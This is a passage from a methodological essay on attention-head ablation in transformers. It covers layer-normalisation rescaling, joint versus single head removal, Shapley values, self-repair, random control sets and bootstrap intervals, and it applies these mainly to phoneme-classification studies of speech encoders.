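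To keep the total at 1, the experimenter can set the scores beyond the span to minus infinity before the softmax, which then divides the full weight among the remaining frames. But a head that gave 99% of its attention to a distant pause and 1% to nearby frames would then give the nearby frames 100%, although they had contributed almost nothing before. The two methods measure different things, so a study of attention span should report both.

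Layer normalisation complicates every kind of ablation. After the model adds the heads' contributions to a frame's vector $x$, it subtracts the average $m$ of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-m}{s}$$

The learned scales and constants applied after normalisation don't affect the argument. Suppose one head contributes (3, 3, −3, −3) and the rest sums to (1, −1, 1, −1). The total is (4, 2, −2, −4), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.16, so normalisation shrinks the rest to (0.32, −0.32, 0.32, −0.32). Without the head, the standard deviation is 1 and the rest stays at (1, −1, 1, −1), about three times as large as with the head.

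Removing a head therefore also amplifies what remains, which can help or harm the classification. The effect is usually smaller when the head is one of twelve. To measure the effect, the experimenter can store $m$ and $s$ for every frame of the intact run and reuse them in the ablated run. If the loss in accuracy stays about the same, rescaling did not cause the loss.

### Checks before trusting the code

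A few short tests on one recording can catch most of these errors:

- **Repeat the intact run.** Switch off dropout, the random removal of values during training, and run the model twice. The outputs should match. They should still match after the experimenter installs the ablation code without selecting a head, and again after removing the code.
- **Compare the three places.** Zeroing the map, the head's output and its block of the projection should give the same predictions up to rounding.
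- **Check the slice.** Huang's code includes tests on a small GPT-2 which confirm that the ablation zeroes exactly the requested head's numbers before the projection and changes no others.
- **Subtract.** The difference between the layer's attention output with and without the head should equal $O_hW^O_h$. The two-head example above makes a good test case: the code should return (1, −1), not (0, 2).
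- **Switch off every head.** Then change the input features of one frame. Only that frame's prediction should change, provided that the readout takes one frame at a time. If others change too, information is still passing between frames.
- **Check the padding.** Rows of a uniform or identity map should add up to 1 over the real frames, with no weight on empty ones.

When an ablation has no effect, the experimenter also needs to check that it could have changed the result. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) includes such a check for Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov selected the heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation, then zeroed them in one set of runs and gave them uniform attention maps in another. The score for predicting which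 genes respond when another gene is suppressed stayed between 0.701 and 0.704, compared with 0.704 for the intact model. Kendiukhov confirmed that the interventions had changed the model's internal vectors, which rules out the possibility that the ablation code did nothing.

That check does not rule out a score taken from too early a point in the model. The intact score of 0.704 matches the one Kendiukhov reports for predictions made from the attention maps of layer 13. If the ablation runs used those maps too, no change after that point could have affected the score. This would explain why it stayed at exactly 0.704 after removing all the heads in layer 14, or the feed-forward networks of layers 13 to 15. Phoneme studies avoid the problem if the readout uses the encoder's final output, but if it uses a middle layer, removing heads above that layer cannot change the score.

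## Removing several heads together

Code that can remove one head correctly can remove any set of heads. TERA's 36 heads form about 69 billion different sets, so experimenters test only a few of them, usually in one of three ways:

- **Single removal.** Switch off one head, measure the score and restore the head before testing the next.
- **Cumulative removal.** Switch off heads one after another without restoring any, and plot the score after each step.
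- **Keep-only removal.** Switch off every head outside a chosen set.

These designs can produce very different results for the same heads. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) asked the text model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for words that rhyme with a given word. Three of its heads, one in layer 12 and two in layer 14, had nearly identical attention patterns. With all three set to zero, the model could no longer produce a rhyme as a single token (a word or piece of a word). Instead, it built answers from two tokens, such as "l" and "ush" for "plush", and these did not always rhyme. When the researchers left any one of the three heads intact, the model rhymed as before.

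If the model needs only one of three heads to classify phonemes, all three would look dispensable when removed one at a time. If they were removed cumulatively, performance would drop only when the last one was removed, so the whole loss would be attributed to whichever head came last.

Speech models may contain groups of heads that can replace each other. In *Analysis of Self-Attention Head Diversity for Conformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition*, Audhkhasi, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that the outputs of attention heads become highly correlated during training in the Conformer, a speech recogniser that combines attention with convolution. Correlated heads can't necessarily replace each other, but the finding makes it more likely that removing one head at a time understates what a group of heads does.

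### What a cumulative curve measures

Let $R_i$ be the set of heads removed after step $i$ of a cumulative ablation. The drop at that step is

$$\delta_i = S(H\setminus R_{i-1})-S(H\setminus R_i)$$

This is the effect of removing the $i$-th head from a model that already lacks the heads before it. A head's drop depends on the order of removal, because the order determines which heads are already gone. If the experimenter removes every head, in any order, the drops add up to the difference between the intact score and the all-heads-off baseline.

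Each ranking in the 2020 study contained all 144 heads, so the study's three curves would end at the same accuracy if removal continued to the last head. A curve that has fallen below that final accuracy has to rise again. This could account for the recovery that Yang and colleagues saw after removing the 24 most diagonal heads. The recovery shows that vertical and global heads lower accuracy once the most diagonal heads are gone. Yang and colleagues took it as evidence that these heads harm phoneme information, but the heads may not lower accuracy in the intact model.

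Groups of different sizes need to be compared with equal numbers of heads removed. In a hypothetical model with 8 diagonal and 20 vertical heads, removing all 8 diagonal heads lowers accuracy by 16 points, while removing the first 8 vertical heads lowers it by only 2. The diagonal heads matter far more at equal numbers, even though removing all 20 vertical heads lowers accuracy by 20 points. Dividing each group's total drop by its size is a poor substitute, because the drop rarely grows in proportion to the number of heads removed. The order of removal within a group also affects the curve, so it helps to measure the curve for several random orders and show the spread.

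### Why masking diagonal heads can be worse than masking every head

When Gopinath and Rodriguez masked only the diagonal heads, accuracy fell far below the all-heads-off baseline. They concluded that the heads "rely on each other". However, the same result can occur when every head contributes a fixed amount, regardless of the others.

Take a single frame, and let its margin be the score of the correct phoneme minus the score of the strongest competitor. The model labels the frame correctly if the margin is above 0. Without attention the margin is 0.5. The diagonal heads add 3 to it, and the vertical and global heads together subtract 2:

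| Active heads | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 1.5 | Correct |
| Vertical and global only | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | Wrong |
| None | 0.5 | Correct |

The model classifies this frame correctly with all its heads or with none, but incorrectly when only the diagonal heads are removed. The diagonal heads don't interact with the vertical and global heads. The vertical and global heads make the classification worse, but in the intact model the diagonal heads outweigh that effect.

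On this additive account, the margin with only the diagonal heads active would be 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, so removing the other heads from the intact model should improve classification. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that phoneme accuracy rose when they removed global or vertical heads.

Gopinath and Rodriguez mostly saw accuracy fall slightly. If vertical and global heads together subtract from the margin, at least one of the two groups must be harmful, and removing that group should raise accuracy. The slight losses therefore suggest an interaction, in which these heads help a little alongside the diagonal heads and do harm without them. The fall below the baseline is not enough on its own to show that the heads depend on each other, but the two results together support that conclusion.

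### The combination that neither study reports

Two groups of heads, each either on or off, give four combinations. For the English model, the 2024 study supplies three:

| | Vertical and global heads on | Vertical and global heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal heads on | 71.5% | Not reported |
| Diagonal heads off | Far below 39% | About 39% |

Write $D$ for the diagonal heads and $R$ for the rest. The interaction is the effect of the diagonal heads with the rest present, minus their effect with the rest absent:

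$$I=\big[S(D\cup R)-S(R)\big]-\big[S(D)-S(\varnothing)\big]$$

If the effects on accuracy add up, $I$ is 0 and the missing value is $S(D)=71.5+39-S(R)$. For instance, if accuracy without the diagonal heads were 30%, the model should reach 80.5% with only the diagonal heads. Since $S(R)$ is below 39%, the additive prediction is above the intact model's 71.5%. A result below 71.5% would show that the effects do not add up. Measuring $S(D)$ takes one more run, with the vertical and global heads masked together.

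Even the complete table would need care, because accuracy registers only whether a margin is above or below 0. Here are two frames in which each group again adds a fixed amount to the margin. The first is the frame from before. The second has a margin of −3 without attention, and each group adds 2:

| Active heads | Margin of frame 1 | Margin of frame 2 | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
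| Diagonal only | 3.5 | −1 | 1 of 2 |
| Vertical and global only | −1.5 | −1 | 0 of 2 |
| None | 0.5 | −3 | 1 of 2 |

Removing the vertical and global heads lowers accuracy when the diagonal heads are on and raises it when they are off, as in the 2024 results. The margins are purely additive, even though this pattern looks like an interaction. The pattern arises because the vertical and global heads harm one frame and help the other. Recording the average margin as well as the accuracy reveals the difference. In the order of the table, the averages are 1.25, 1.25, −1.25 and −1.25, and their interaction is 0.

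### Unfamiliar input as a rival explanation

The fall below the baseline may also occur because ablation gives later layers and a frozen readout unfamiliar input. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) also stresses this risk.

Unfamiliar input alone is not enough to explain why masking some heads lowers the score more than masking all of them, because the readout receives unfamiliar input in both cases. One possibility is that the groups of heads add constants that cancel. If the diagonal heads add 5 to one number in every frame's representation and the other heads subtract 5, that number is the same whether all the heads are intact or all are masked. Masking only the diagonal heads lowers it by 5 in every frame, which may change many labels even though neither constant carries information about phonemes.

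Mean ablation would test this idea because it keeps the diagonal heads' constant of 5. If accuracy returned to the all-heads-off level or higher, the loss of the constant would explain the fall. Without this run, we can't tell from the published curves whether accuracy fell because of harmful heads or a disturbed balance.

### Shapley values

When the effect of a head depends on which other heads are present, one way to give it a single score is to average over all the possibilities. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, does this. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies it to attention heads by giving each head a gate that is either 0 or 1. The value of a set of heads is its score above the all-heads-off baseline, $V(A)=S(A)-S(\varnothing)$. Starting with every head off, imagine switching the heads on one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value of head $h$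 is the average gain at the moment when it comes on:

$$\varphi_h=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big[V(A_\pi\cup\{h\})-V(A_\pi)\Big]$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all orders, and $A_\pi$ contains the heads already on when $h$'s turn comes in order $\pi$.

The diagonal heads and the rest can each count as one player. In the additive example, the diagonal heads add 3 and the others subtract 2 in either order, so the Shapley values are 3 and −2. To match the slight losses that Gopinath and Rodriguez saw, change one number, so that the margin with only the diagonal heads is 1.3 instead of 3.5:

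| Order | Gain from the diagonal heads | Gain from the other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal heads first | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Other heads first | 3 | −2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.9 | −0.9 |

The two Shapley values add up to 1, the full effect of attention on the margin (from 0.5 to 1.5), so they divide the credit fairly. But the other heads get −0.9 even though they raise the intact model's margin by 0.2. Half of that average comes from a model without diagonal heads, which nobody uses. The effects of removal from the intact model (3 and 0.2) are more relevant to a claim about what the trained model relies on.

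The Shapley value is more useful for groups like the three rhyming heads. If rhyming works when any one of them is on and fails when all three are off, the first head switched on gets all the credit. Each head comes first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. Removing one head at a time would give all three a score of 0.

An exact calculation for TERA would require testing all 69 billion sets of heads, but removing heads in randomly sampled orders gives an estimate. Two hundred orders take about 7,000 runs, which is practical for such a small encoder.

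Some published Shapley values and interactions measure something other than the damage from removing heads. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, calculates them from the positions that heads attend to most. Pairs of heads in the first layer of the text model BERT scored about 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as high redundancy. But the study used 500 examples, and 6.215 is also ln 500, the highest entropy that 500 examples can have. Every pair would get this score if each head's attention differed from one example to the next, so the score may reflect the sample size more than redundancy.

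### Self-repair

Heads can also affect one another's ablation results because later parts of the model respond when a head is removed. Researchers call this response self-repair when it offsets part of the damage. The measurements below all come from text models.

In these models, the score of each possible next word is roughly a sum of contributions from individual components. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the correct word's score by itself, so removing the head would lower the score by that amount if nothing else changed. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, because self-repair makes up the other 0.3.

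*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. The researchers applied resample ablation to whole attention layers, one at a time. In their examples, one later attention layer then contributed more to the model's preferred word. Late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce that word's score, also reduced it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier work had suggested dropout in training as the cause, but this model was trained without dropout.

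Rushing and Nanda removed single heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average, and it varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so that the model did better without the head. They identified two causes:

- **Rescaling.** On the words for which a head mattered most, amplification by layer normalisation restored about 30% of its direct effect on average, although they treat the figure as rough. For one head that they examined closely, zero ablation triggered the amplification on every such word, compared with 91% of them for resample ablation.
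- **Lost opposition.** Some later neurons partly cancel what an earlier component adds. If a component adds $x$ to a score and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the first also ends the subtraction. The score falls by only $0.3x$.

An attention head can supply such opposition too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of a word if earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. For example, it lowers the score of a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". Without the heads that predict the repeated word, it has nothing to suppress. In a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name, this head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the researchers removed the three main heads that copy names. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend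 more to a name when the earlier heads that copy it are removed.

### Is the compensation there before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that lost opposition is the general explanation. In their view, later components oppose the signal all the time, rather than starting to compensate when something breaks, and an ablation releases that opposition.

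Comparing a model before and after a deletion can't show whether a component switched on or stopped opposing, because both can produce the same change. Ahmad and colleagues therefore weakened the signal in steps. Four text models judged whether statements were true or false, and one or two neurons in each accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of doses, $\lambda$. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value for a statement, −1 is its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between.

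For example, a neuron might have a value of 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart. Replacing the value with the average, 4, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives doses that the experimenter didn't choose. For the true statement, the dose is −4, which pushes the neuron far past its value for "false". For the false statement, the dose is +4, which strengthens the signal instead of removing it.

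If a later component switched on only after a loss, its contribution to the correct verdict would stay flat at first and then rise. Steady opposition would give a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how component $r$ responds to the signal, and $\mathrm{own}_r$ is its contribution at a dose of 0. With $\mathrm{own}_r=0$ and $\gamma_r=-0.5$, the component contributes −0.5 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is removed. This change would be counted as a repair of 0.5 in an ablation study, although the component has only stopped contributing against the verdict.

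Of 81 later components (neurons and similar small units), 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, and the 16 with positive slopes reinforced the signal. In the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads followed a linear trend, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had by far the steepest slope.

This is good evidence that the compensation is gradual, but weaker evidence for one general explanation. The main experiments used a single task and components chosen for their links to words about truth and falsity, and the test on heads covered ten heads in one model. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well, but a curve predicted them better. A component with a negative slope also did not necessarily oppose the answer in the intact model. For example, a component with $\mathrm{own}_r=0.3$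 and $\gamma_r=-0.1$ contributes 0.2 before the ablation and 0.3 at a dose of 0, as a backup head would.

The distinction affects how to interpret a small ablation effect. Suppose a diagonal head adds 1 to the margin and a later head subtracts 0.7 in response. The model gains only 0.3 from the diagonal head, so an ablation effect of 0.3 accurately measures what the model would lose, even though the head's direct contribution is larger. If the later head instead adds 0.7 only when the diagonal head is removed, the ablation effect is still 0.3, but it understates the diagonal head's contribution to the intact model, which is the full 1.

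Neither phoneme study measured how later heads responded to a removal. An experimenter could measure this by storing the later heads' outputs from the intact run and reusing them in the ablated run. If removing a first-layer head lowers accuracy by 6 points with the later heads held fixed and by 2 points when they can respond, their response offsets 4 points. In TERA, later heads can respond only to the removal of one of the 24 heads in the first two layers, because only layer normalisation and a feed-forward network follow the third layer's attention.

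## Measuring the loss and comparing it with controls

A correct ablation measures a loss, such as a drop in accuracy of 4 percentage points. To judge whether the drop is large, the reader needs to know how far accuracy could have dropped and how far it drops when the experimenter removes other heads instead.

### The range in which a drop can show

In the 2024 study by Gopinath and Rodriguez, the range between the intact model and the all-heads-off baseline was 32.5 points in English (71.5% to about 39%) but only 5.3 in Turkish (49.9% to about 44.6%). The same drop is therefore a much larger part of what attention contributes in Turkish. In the notation used earlier, the share of that contribution lost without the heads in $C$ is

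$$\text{share lost}=\frac{S(H)-S(H\setminus C)}{S(H)-S(\varnothing)}$$

| Drop in accuracy | Share lost, English | Share lost, Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 38% |
| 4 points | 12% | 75% |
| 8 points | 25% | 151% |

If both languages share one percentage axis, the Turkish curves will look flatter even when ablating the heads causes the same relative loss in both languages. A smaller drop in Turkish is therefore weak evidence that classifying Turkish phonemes depends less on a category of heads.

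Dividing by the range magnifies measurement error when the range is small. An error of half a point in the drop changes the English share by 1.5 percentage points and the Turkish share by 9.4. It is best to report both the drop in points and the share.

A share above 100% is possible because accuracy can fall below the all-heads-off baseline, as it did by a wide margin in both models when only the diagonal heads were off. A more natural floor is the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the most common class, but neither phoneme study reports it.

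### Label errors and silence

Label errors near phoneme boundaries narrow the range by lowering the highest score a classifier can reach. A 10-millisecond error mislabels one frame in eight of an 80-millisecond phoneme. The evaluation by McAuliffe and colleagues allows a rough estimate for a whole corpus. Their TIMIT benchmark has 216,284 phones in 5.38 hours, or about 90 milliseconds per phone. Version 3.0 of the Montreal Forced Aligner, with its standard American English phone set, misplaced phone boundaries by 12.1 milliseconds on average, and 38% of them by more than 10 milliseconds. With about one boundary per phone, about 12.1/90, or 13%, of frames get the wrong label, so a perfect classifier would score about 87%.

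Label errors that are unrelated to the model shrink every measured drop in accuracy by the same proportion, so a true drop of 20 points would appear as about 17. Systematic errors are a bigger problem. Suppose the aligner always places the end of a stop closure one frame late. A readout trained on these labels can learn to reproduce the error if some head carries the information that the burst came one frame earlier. Removing that head lowers the measured accuracy, even though the head did not help recognise the stop.

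The Turkish labels are probably worse, but nobody has published their error rate. McAuliffe and colleagues did not include Turkish in their tests. They trained the current Turkish model on 127.8 hours of speech, compared with 3,500 for their global English model, and they warn that Common Voice recordings are especially likely to contain background noise or other people's speech.

Label errors alone do not explain the narrow Turkish range. If Turkish were as easy as English and 30% of its labels were wrong at random, the intact model would score about 50%, as it did. But the model without attention would score about 27%, and it actually scored 44.6%. That score may be higher because the Turkish recordings contain more silence, which is easy to label from a single frame, or because the researchers retrained the readout after masking.

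Silence distorts frame accuracy in any language. The telephone recordings used by *Dynamic Behaviour of Connectionist Speech Recognition with Strong Latency Constraints* (2024) had so many more silent frames than frames of any phonetic class that the researchers cut part of the silence at both ends of each utterance. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) excludes silence from its phone classification on TIMIT. It also gives each 40-millisecond window a purity score, the fraction of the window that the most prominent phone covers. About 71% of the windows were "clean", with a purity of at least 0.80.

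A phoneme ablation could use the same method and report accuracy twice, once for all frames and once for clean frames without silence. If removing the diagonal heads lowers accuracy as much on clean frames as on all frames, misplaced boundaries cannot be the main cause of the drop.

### Accuracy by phoneme

One overall figure can hide a severe loss in a rare class. Here are 1,000 invented frames, before and after the removal of some heads:

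| Class | Frames | Correct, intact | Correct, heads removed | Drop within the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 300 | 290 | 290 | 0 points |
| Vowels | 400 | 300 | 290 | 2.5 points |
| Stops | 100 | 60 | 20 | 40 points |
| Other consonants | 200 | 120 | 110 | 5 points |
| All | 1,000 | 770 | 710 | 6 points |

Overall accuracy drops by 6 points, or by 8.6 points when silence is excluded. When every class is weighted equally, the drop is 11.9 points. Stops make up a tenth of the frames but account for two thirds of the new errors. This pattern is expected if the heads collect evidence from nearby frames, because identifying a closure depends on that evidence more than identifying a vowel does. An equal loss in every class would suggest that the ablation had simply disturbed the readout.

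A confusion matrix counts how often the model gives each label to each true phoneme, so it shows which errors the model makes. If the ablated model mixes up [p], [t] and [k], it still recognises a closure but has lost the evidence about which stop it is. If it labels closures as silence, it no longer connects them with the burst that follows. If it gives the same few labels to frames of every kind, the damage is too broad to reveal anything about stops.

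### Log-probability

A graded alternative to accuracy is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the readout gives to the correct phoneme, measured in nats. If this probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40 in one frame and the next most likely phoneme has 0.30, the label stays correct and accuracy does not change, but log-probability falls by 0.81 nats. If the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.35 in another frame and a phoneme with 0.38 becomes the predicted label, the frame counts as an error, although log-probability has fallen by only 0.13 nats.

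When a label is wrong, a confident and correct readout gets a very low log-probability, perhaps −6.9 nats for a probability of 0.001. An ablation that makes the readout less certain raises this score and so hides part of the damage. Clean frames are therefore even more useful for log-probability than for accuracy.

The loss can also be too close to zero to rank heads reliably. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ranked the heads of four text models by how much removing each one lowered the log-probability of the final answer to a mathematical problem. The models had usually stated the answer in their reasoning already, so the remaining loss was at most 0.0036 nats, and the ranking was close to arbitrary. Two of the models were 27.6 and 32.2 points less accurate when heads were removed by this ranking than when they were removed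 by a ranking based on the reasoning text. Frames of silence or steady vowels may be just as uninformative for ranking heads in a speech model.

One ablation can reduce accuracy more than another but reduce log-probability less. In one of Mishra's larger models, the ranking by final answers led to accuracy about 20 points lower but a slightly better log-probability on the reasoning text. The accuracy difference was uncertain, with an interval from −7 to 38 points. Reporting both measures lets readers see such differences.

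### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2

Huang examined how much these choices matter in GPT-2 small by zeroing one head at a time and measuring the loss in log-probability on two tasks, each with 200 examples. In the target task, copying, the model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The control task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20.

The first comparison was between correct ablation and the program that zeroed numbers after the output projection instead of before it. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057. Their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. The measured effects differed by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than twice the effect of a typical head.

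GPT-2 solved none of the additions, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. It copied correctly in 99.5% of cases, so accuracy on copying would change little unless an ablation did severe damage. The log-probability of the right word averaged −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44, so it could fall considerably even while the right word still ranked first.

Huang then chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and measured them on the other half. For comparison, he drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five and contained none of them. He repeated the whole procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads:

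| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for the five chosen heads | 0.412 nats | 0.586 nats |
| Average loss for random heads | 0.029 nats | 0.080 nats |
| Average loss for layer-matched heads | 0.051 nats | 0.054 nats |
| Copying loss minus addition loss, chosen heads | 0.139 nats | 0.492 nats |
| Same difference, average for random heads | 0.011 nats | 0.023 nats |

The effect on copying in GPT-2 was real and repeatable. None of the control sets affected copying as much as the five chosen heads did, and all 144 heads ranked in almost the same order in both halves of the data.

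It was much less clear that the heads were specific to copying. Removing them also raised the loss on addition by 0.27 nats, and 7.8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference between the tasks ($p=0.078$). In a single larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats ($p=0.274$), while the effect on copying remained. In DistilGPT2 the difference was large and no control set matched it.

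The audit has two weaknesses that matter for speech. First, GPT-2 cannot do the additions used as a control task, so a change in the log-probability of their answers is hard to interpret. A control task should be one that the model performs well. Second, Huang averaged the effects of removing single heads and never removed the five heads together. His control sets therefore needed no new runs, because he could average results he already had. The phoneme studies remove heads jointly, so each control set needs its own run.

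### Random heads for comparison

The simplest control for a set of diagonal heads is a random set of the same size, which shows how much damage removing that many heads does in general. A layer-matched set also has the same number of heads in each layer. Layer matching matters for the English TERA model because its diagonal and global heads are strongest in different layers. Without it, a larger drop for diagonal heads could come from their layers rather than their attention patterns. This is less of a concern in the Mockingjay models, whose layers contain a more even mix of the two types.

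Neither phoneme study reports ablating random sets of heads. Yang and colleagues' curves provide a partial control because they compare equal numbers of diagonal, vertical and global heads. But vertical and global heads are selected for having different attention patterns from diagonal ones, and they may even harm performance. Ablating a random set would show how much performance depends on an ordinary group of heads.

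One random set of heads is not enough as a control, because random sets can score very differently. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied a model that answers questions about images. They forced sets of 100 heads to attend to one part of an image and measured how far the answer followed. Layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. Two earlier studies had each compared their heads with only one random set, whose score could have fallen anywhere in that range. None of the 12 head sets that Kadir and Sonntag had selected did better than its random sets in this test. When they instead blocked the heads from the image, the random sets scored close to zero, and the two best selected sets scored 17 and 19 standard deviations above them. The spread of random scores depends on the intervention, so the experimenter has to measure it.

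Mishra's paper gives a stronger reason to test many random heads. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing one particular head lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 68.8% to 1.4%. As controls, Mishra removed three random heads from early layers, one at a time. Removing the first lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, removing the second raised it by 1.8, and removing the third lowered it by 45.4. If Mishra had tested only the first two, the target head would have looked unique. Mishra rightly draws no conclusion from this preliminary test and recommends testing 10 to 20 random heads for each band of layers. Even that may be too few. If removing any one of the most important heads does this much damage, and one head in 30 is that important, three random draws miss all such heads 90% of the time, and 20 draws miss them half the time.

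The number of control sets also limits the strength of the statistical evidence. If $b$ of $R$ control sets do at least as much damage as the set under test, the usual estimate of the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level. The p-value then cannot be lower than 0.048 with 20 control sets, 0.004 with 250, or 0.002 with 500, the number used in *Refit the Probe* (2026). A study of three categories in two languages makes six tests, and the common Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by six. The lowest possible corrected p-value is therefore 0.29 with 20 control sets and 0.024 with 250. For TERA, using 250 control sets for each of six tests takes only 1,500 runs.

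TERA's size also limits the choice of control heads. Each layer has 12 heads, so if seven are diagonal, only five are left and no layer-matched set of seven exists. If four are diagonal, the other eight form 70 possible sets of four. An experimenter can avoid the problem by testing only the three or four most diagonal heads in each layer. Mockingjay has 144 heads, so there are far more sets to choose from.

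In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used a simpler form of matching. They studied heads that help text models tell apart the senses of words such as "lamb", and paired each with a head from the same layer that attended less to the disambiguating word. Removing the target heads clearly did more harm than removing their partners in a model with 14 million parameters, but the difference was tiny in one with 410 million and disappeared in its last layers. This pairing controls for the layer, but using a single partner per head has the same weakness as using a single random set.

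### Separate recordings for selection and scoring

A head selected for its large effect will usually seem less important on new data. Suppose none of TERA's 36 heads has any effect, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The largest of the 36 apparent drops will average about 1 point, but the drop for that same head will average 0 when it is measured again on other recordings.

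Grouping heads by their attention maps before measuring any losses avoids most of this bias. Choosing the number of heads to remove and the category to highlight can introduce the same bias, so the researcher should make these choices on recordings that are not used for the final scores.

*How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) describes a suitable way to split speech data. About half of the frames are used to train the classifier, a quarter to make choices and a quarter to report results. No speaker appears in more than one part, so the classifier cannot do better by having learned a speaker's voice in training.

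When researchers cannot avoid selection, they can apply the same selection to the control. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) repeats its entire search for important heads on data with exchanged labels to see how good a result the search produces by chance. If a phoneme study highlights whichever of three categories causes the largest drop, the fair comparison is the largest drop among three random groups of the same sizes.

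### Intervals and training seeds

The 20 hours of labelled speech in the 2024 study leave about 4 hours for testing, or 1.4 million frames. If these frames were independent, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of only 0.04 points. But neighbouring frames share audio, and all the frames in an utterance share a speaker and a microphone. With $m$ frames per utterance and an average correlation of $r$ between their errors, the standard error grows by a factor of

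$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}$$

For 370 frames and a correlation of just 0.05, this is 4.4, which gives a standard error of 0.18 points.

A bootstrap over utterances takes the correlation into account without the need to estimate it:

1. For each test utterance, record the number of frames, the number the intact model labels correctly and the number the ablated model labels correctly.
2. Draw utterances at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the test set.
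3. Add up the counts and calculate the drop in accuracy.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the drops form the interval.

Both accuracies come from the same resampled utterances, as in the paired bootstrap of *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (2026). Pairing narrows the interval because a noisy recording usually lowers both accuracies and affects their difference less.

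If each speaker contributes several recordings, resampling should draw speakers rather than individual recordings, as *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* does. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) compared resampling methods in simulations where the true difference between two speech recognisers was known. When errors were strongly correlated between utterances, resampling single utterances gave confidence intervals less than half as wide as they should have been, while resampling whole blocks of related utterances gave correct intervals.

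Such an interval describes only one trained encoder. An encoder trained on the same data from different random starting weights may use its heads differently. The 2024 study has one encoder per condition, so a difference between English and Turkish could come from the training runs rather than the languages. The consistent ranking across Yang and colleagues' three encoders is encouraging, although those encoders also differed in gap length.

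Training several seeds per language would settle the matter. Rivière and Trott were able to repeat part of their analysis on nine more training runs of the smallest model they studied because its developers had released them. For TERA, researchers would have to train the encoders themselves. Heads with the same number do not correspond across training runs, so the researchers would have to apply the same grouping rule to each encoder and then compare the losses. They should report the spread between encoders separately from the bootstrap interval, since adding test recordings narrows only the interval.

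### Phonetic damage and general damage

Removing a set of heads can harm phoneme classification more than removing any of the random sets, even if those heads have no special connection with phonemes. In the 2020 study, removing the most diagonal heads also damaged speaker recognition and reconstruction, which suggests that this can happen. To measure how specific the heads are to phonemes, an experimenter can remove the same heads in a second task that the encoder performs well, such as recognising the speaker from a single frame.

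Attention adds a different amount of accuracy to each task, so losses are easier to compare as shares of that amount than as points. Suppose attention adds 32 points to phoneme accuracy and 50 to speaker accuracy. If removing the diagonal heads lowers phoneme accuracy by 16 points and speaker accuracy by 10, the losses are 50% and 20%, a difference of 30 percentage points. Huang's rerun shows why this difference needs controls too. If removing layer-matched sets of heads gives differences between −10 and 15 percentage points, the loss from removing the diagonal heads is unusually specific to phonemes. If removing the diagonal heads instead lowers speaker accuracy by 24 points, the losses are 50% and 48%, and the damage is general. The heads would still be necessary for phoneme classification, but it would be wrong to call them phoneme heads.

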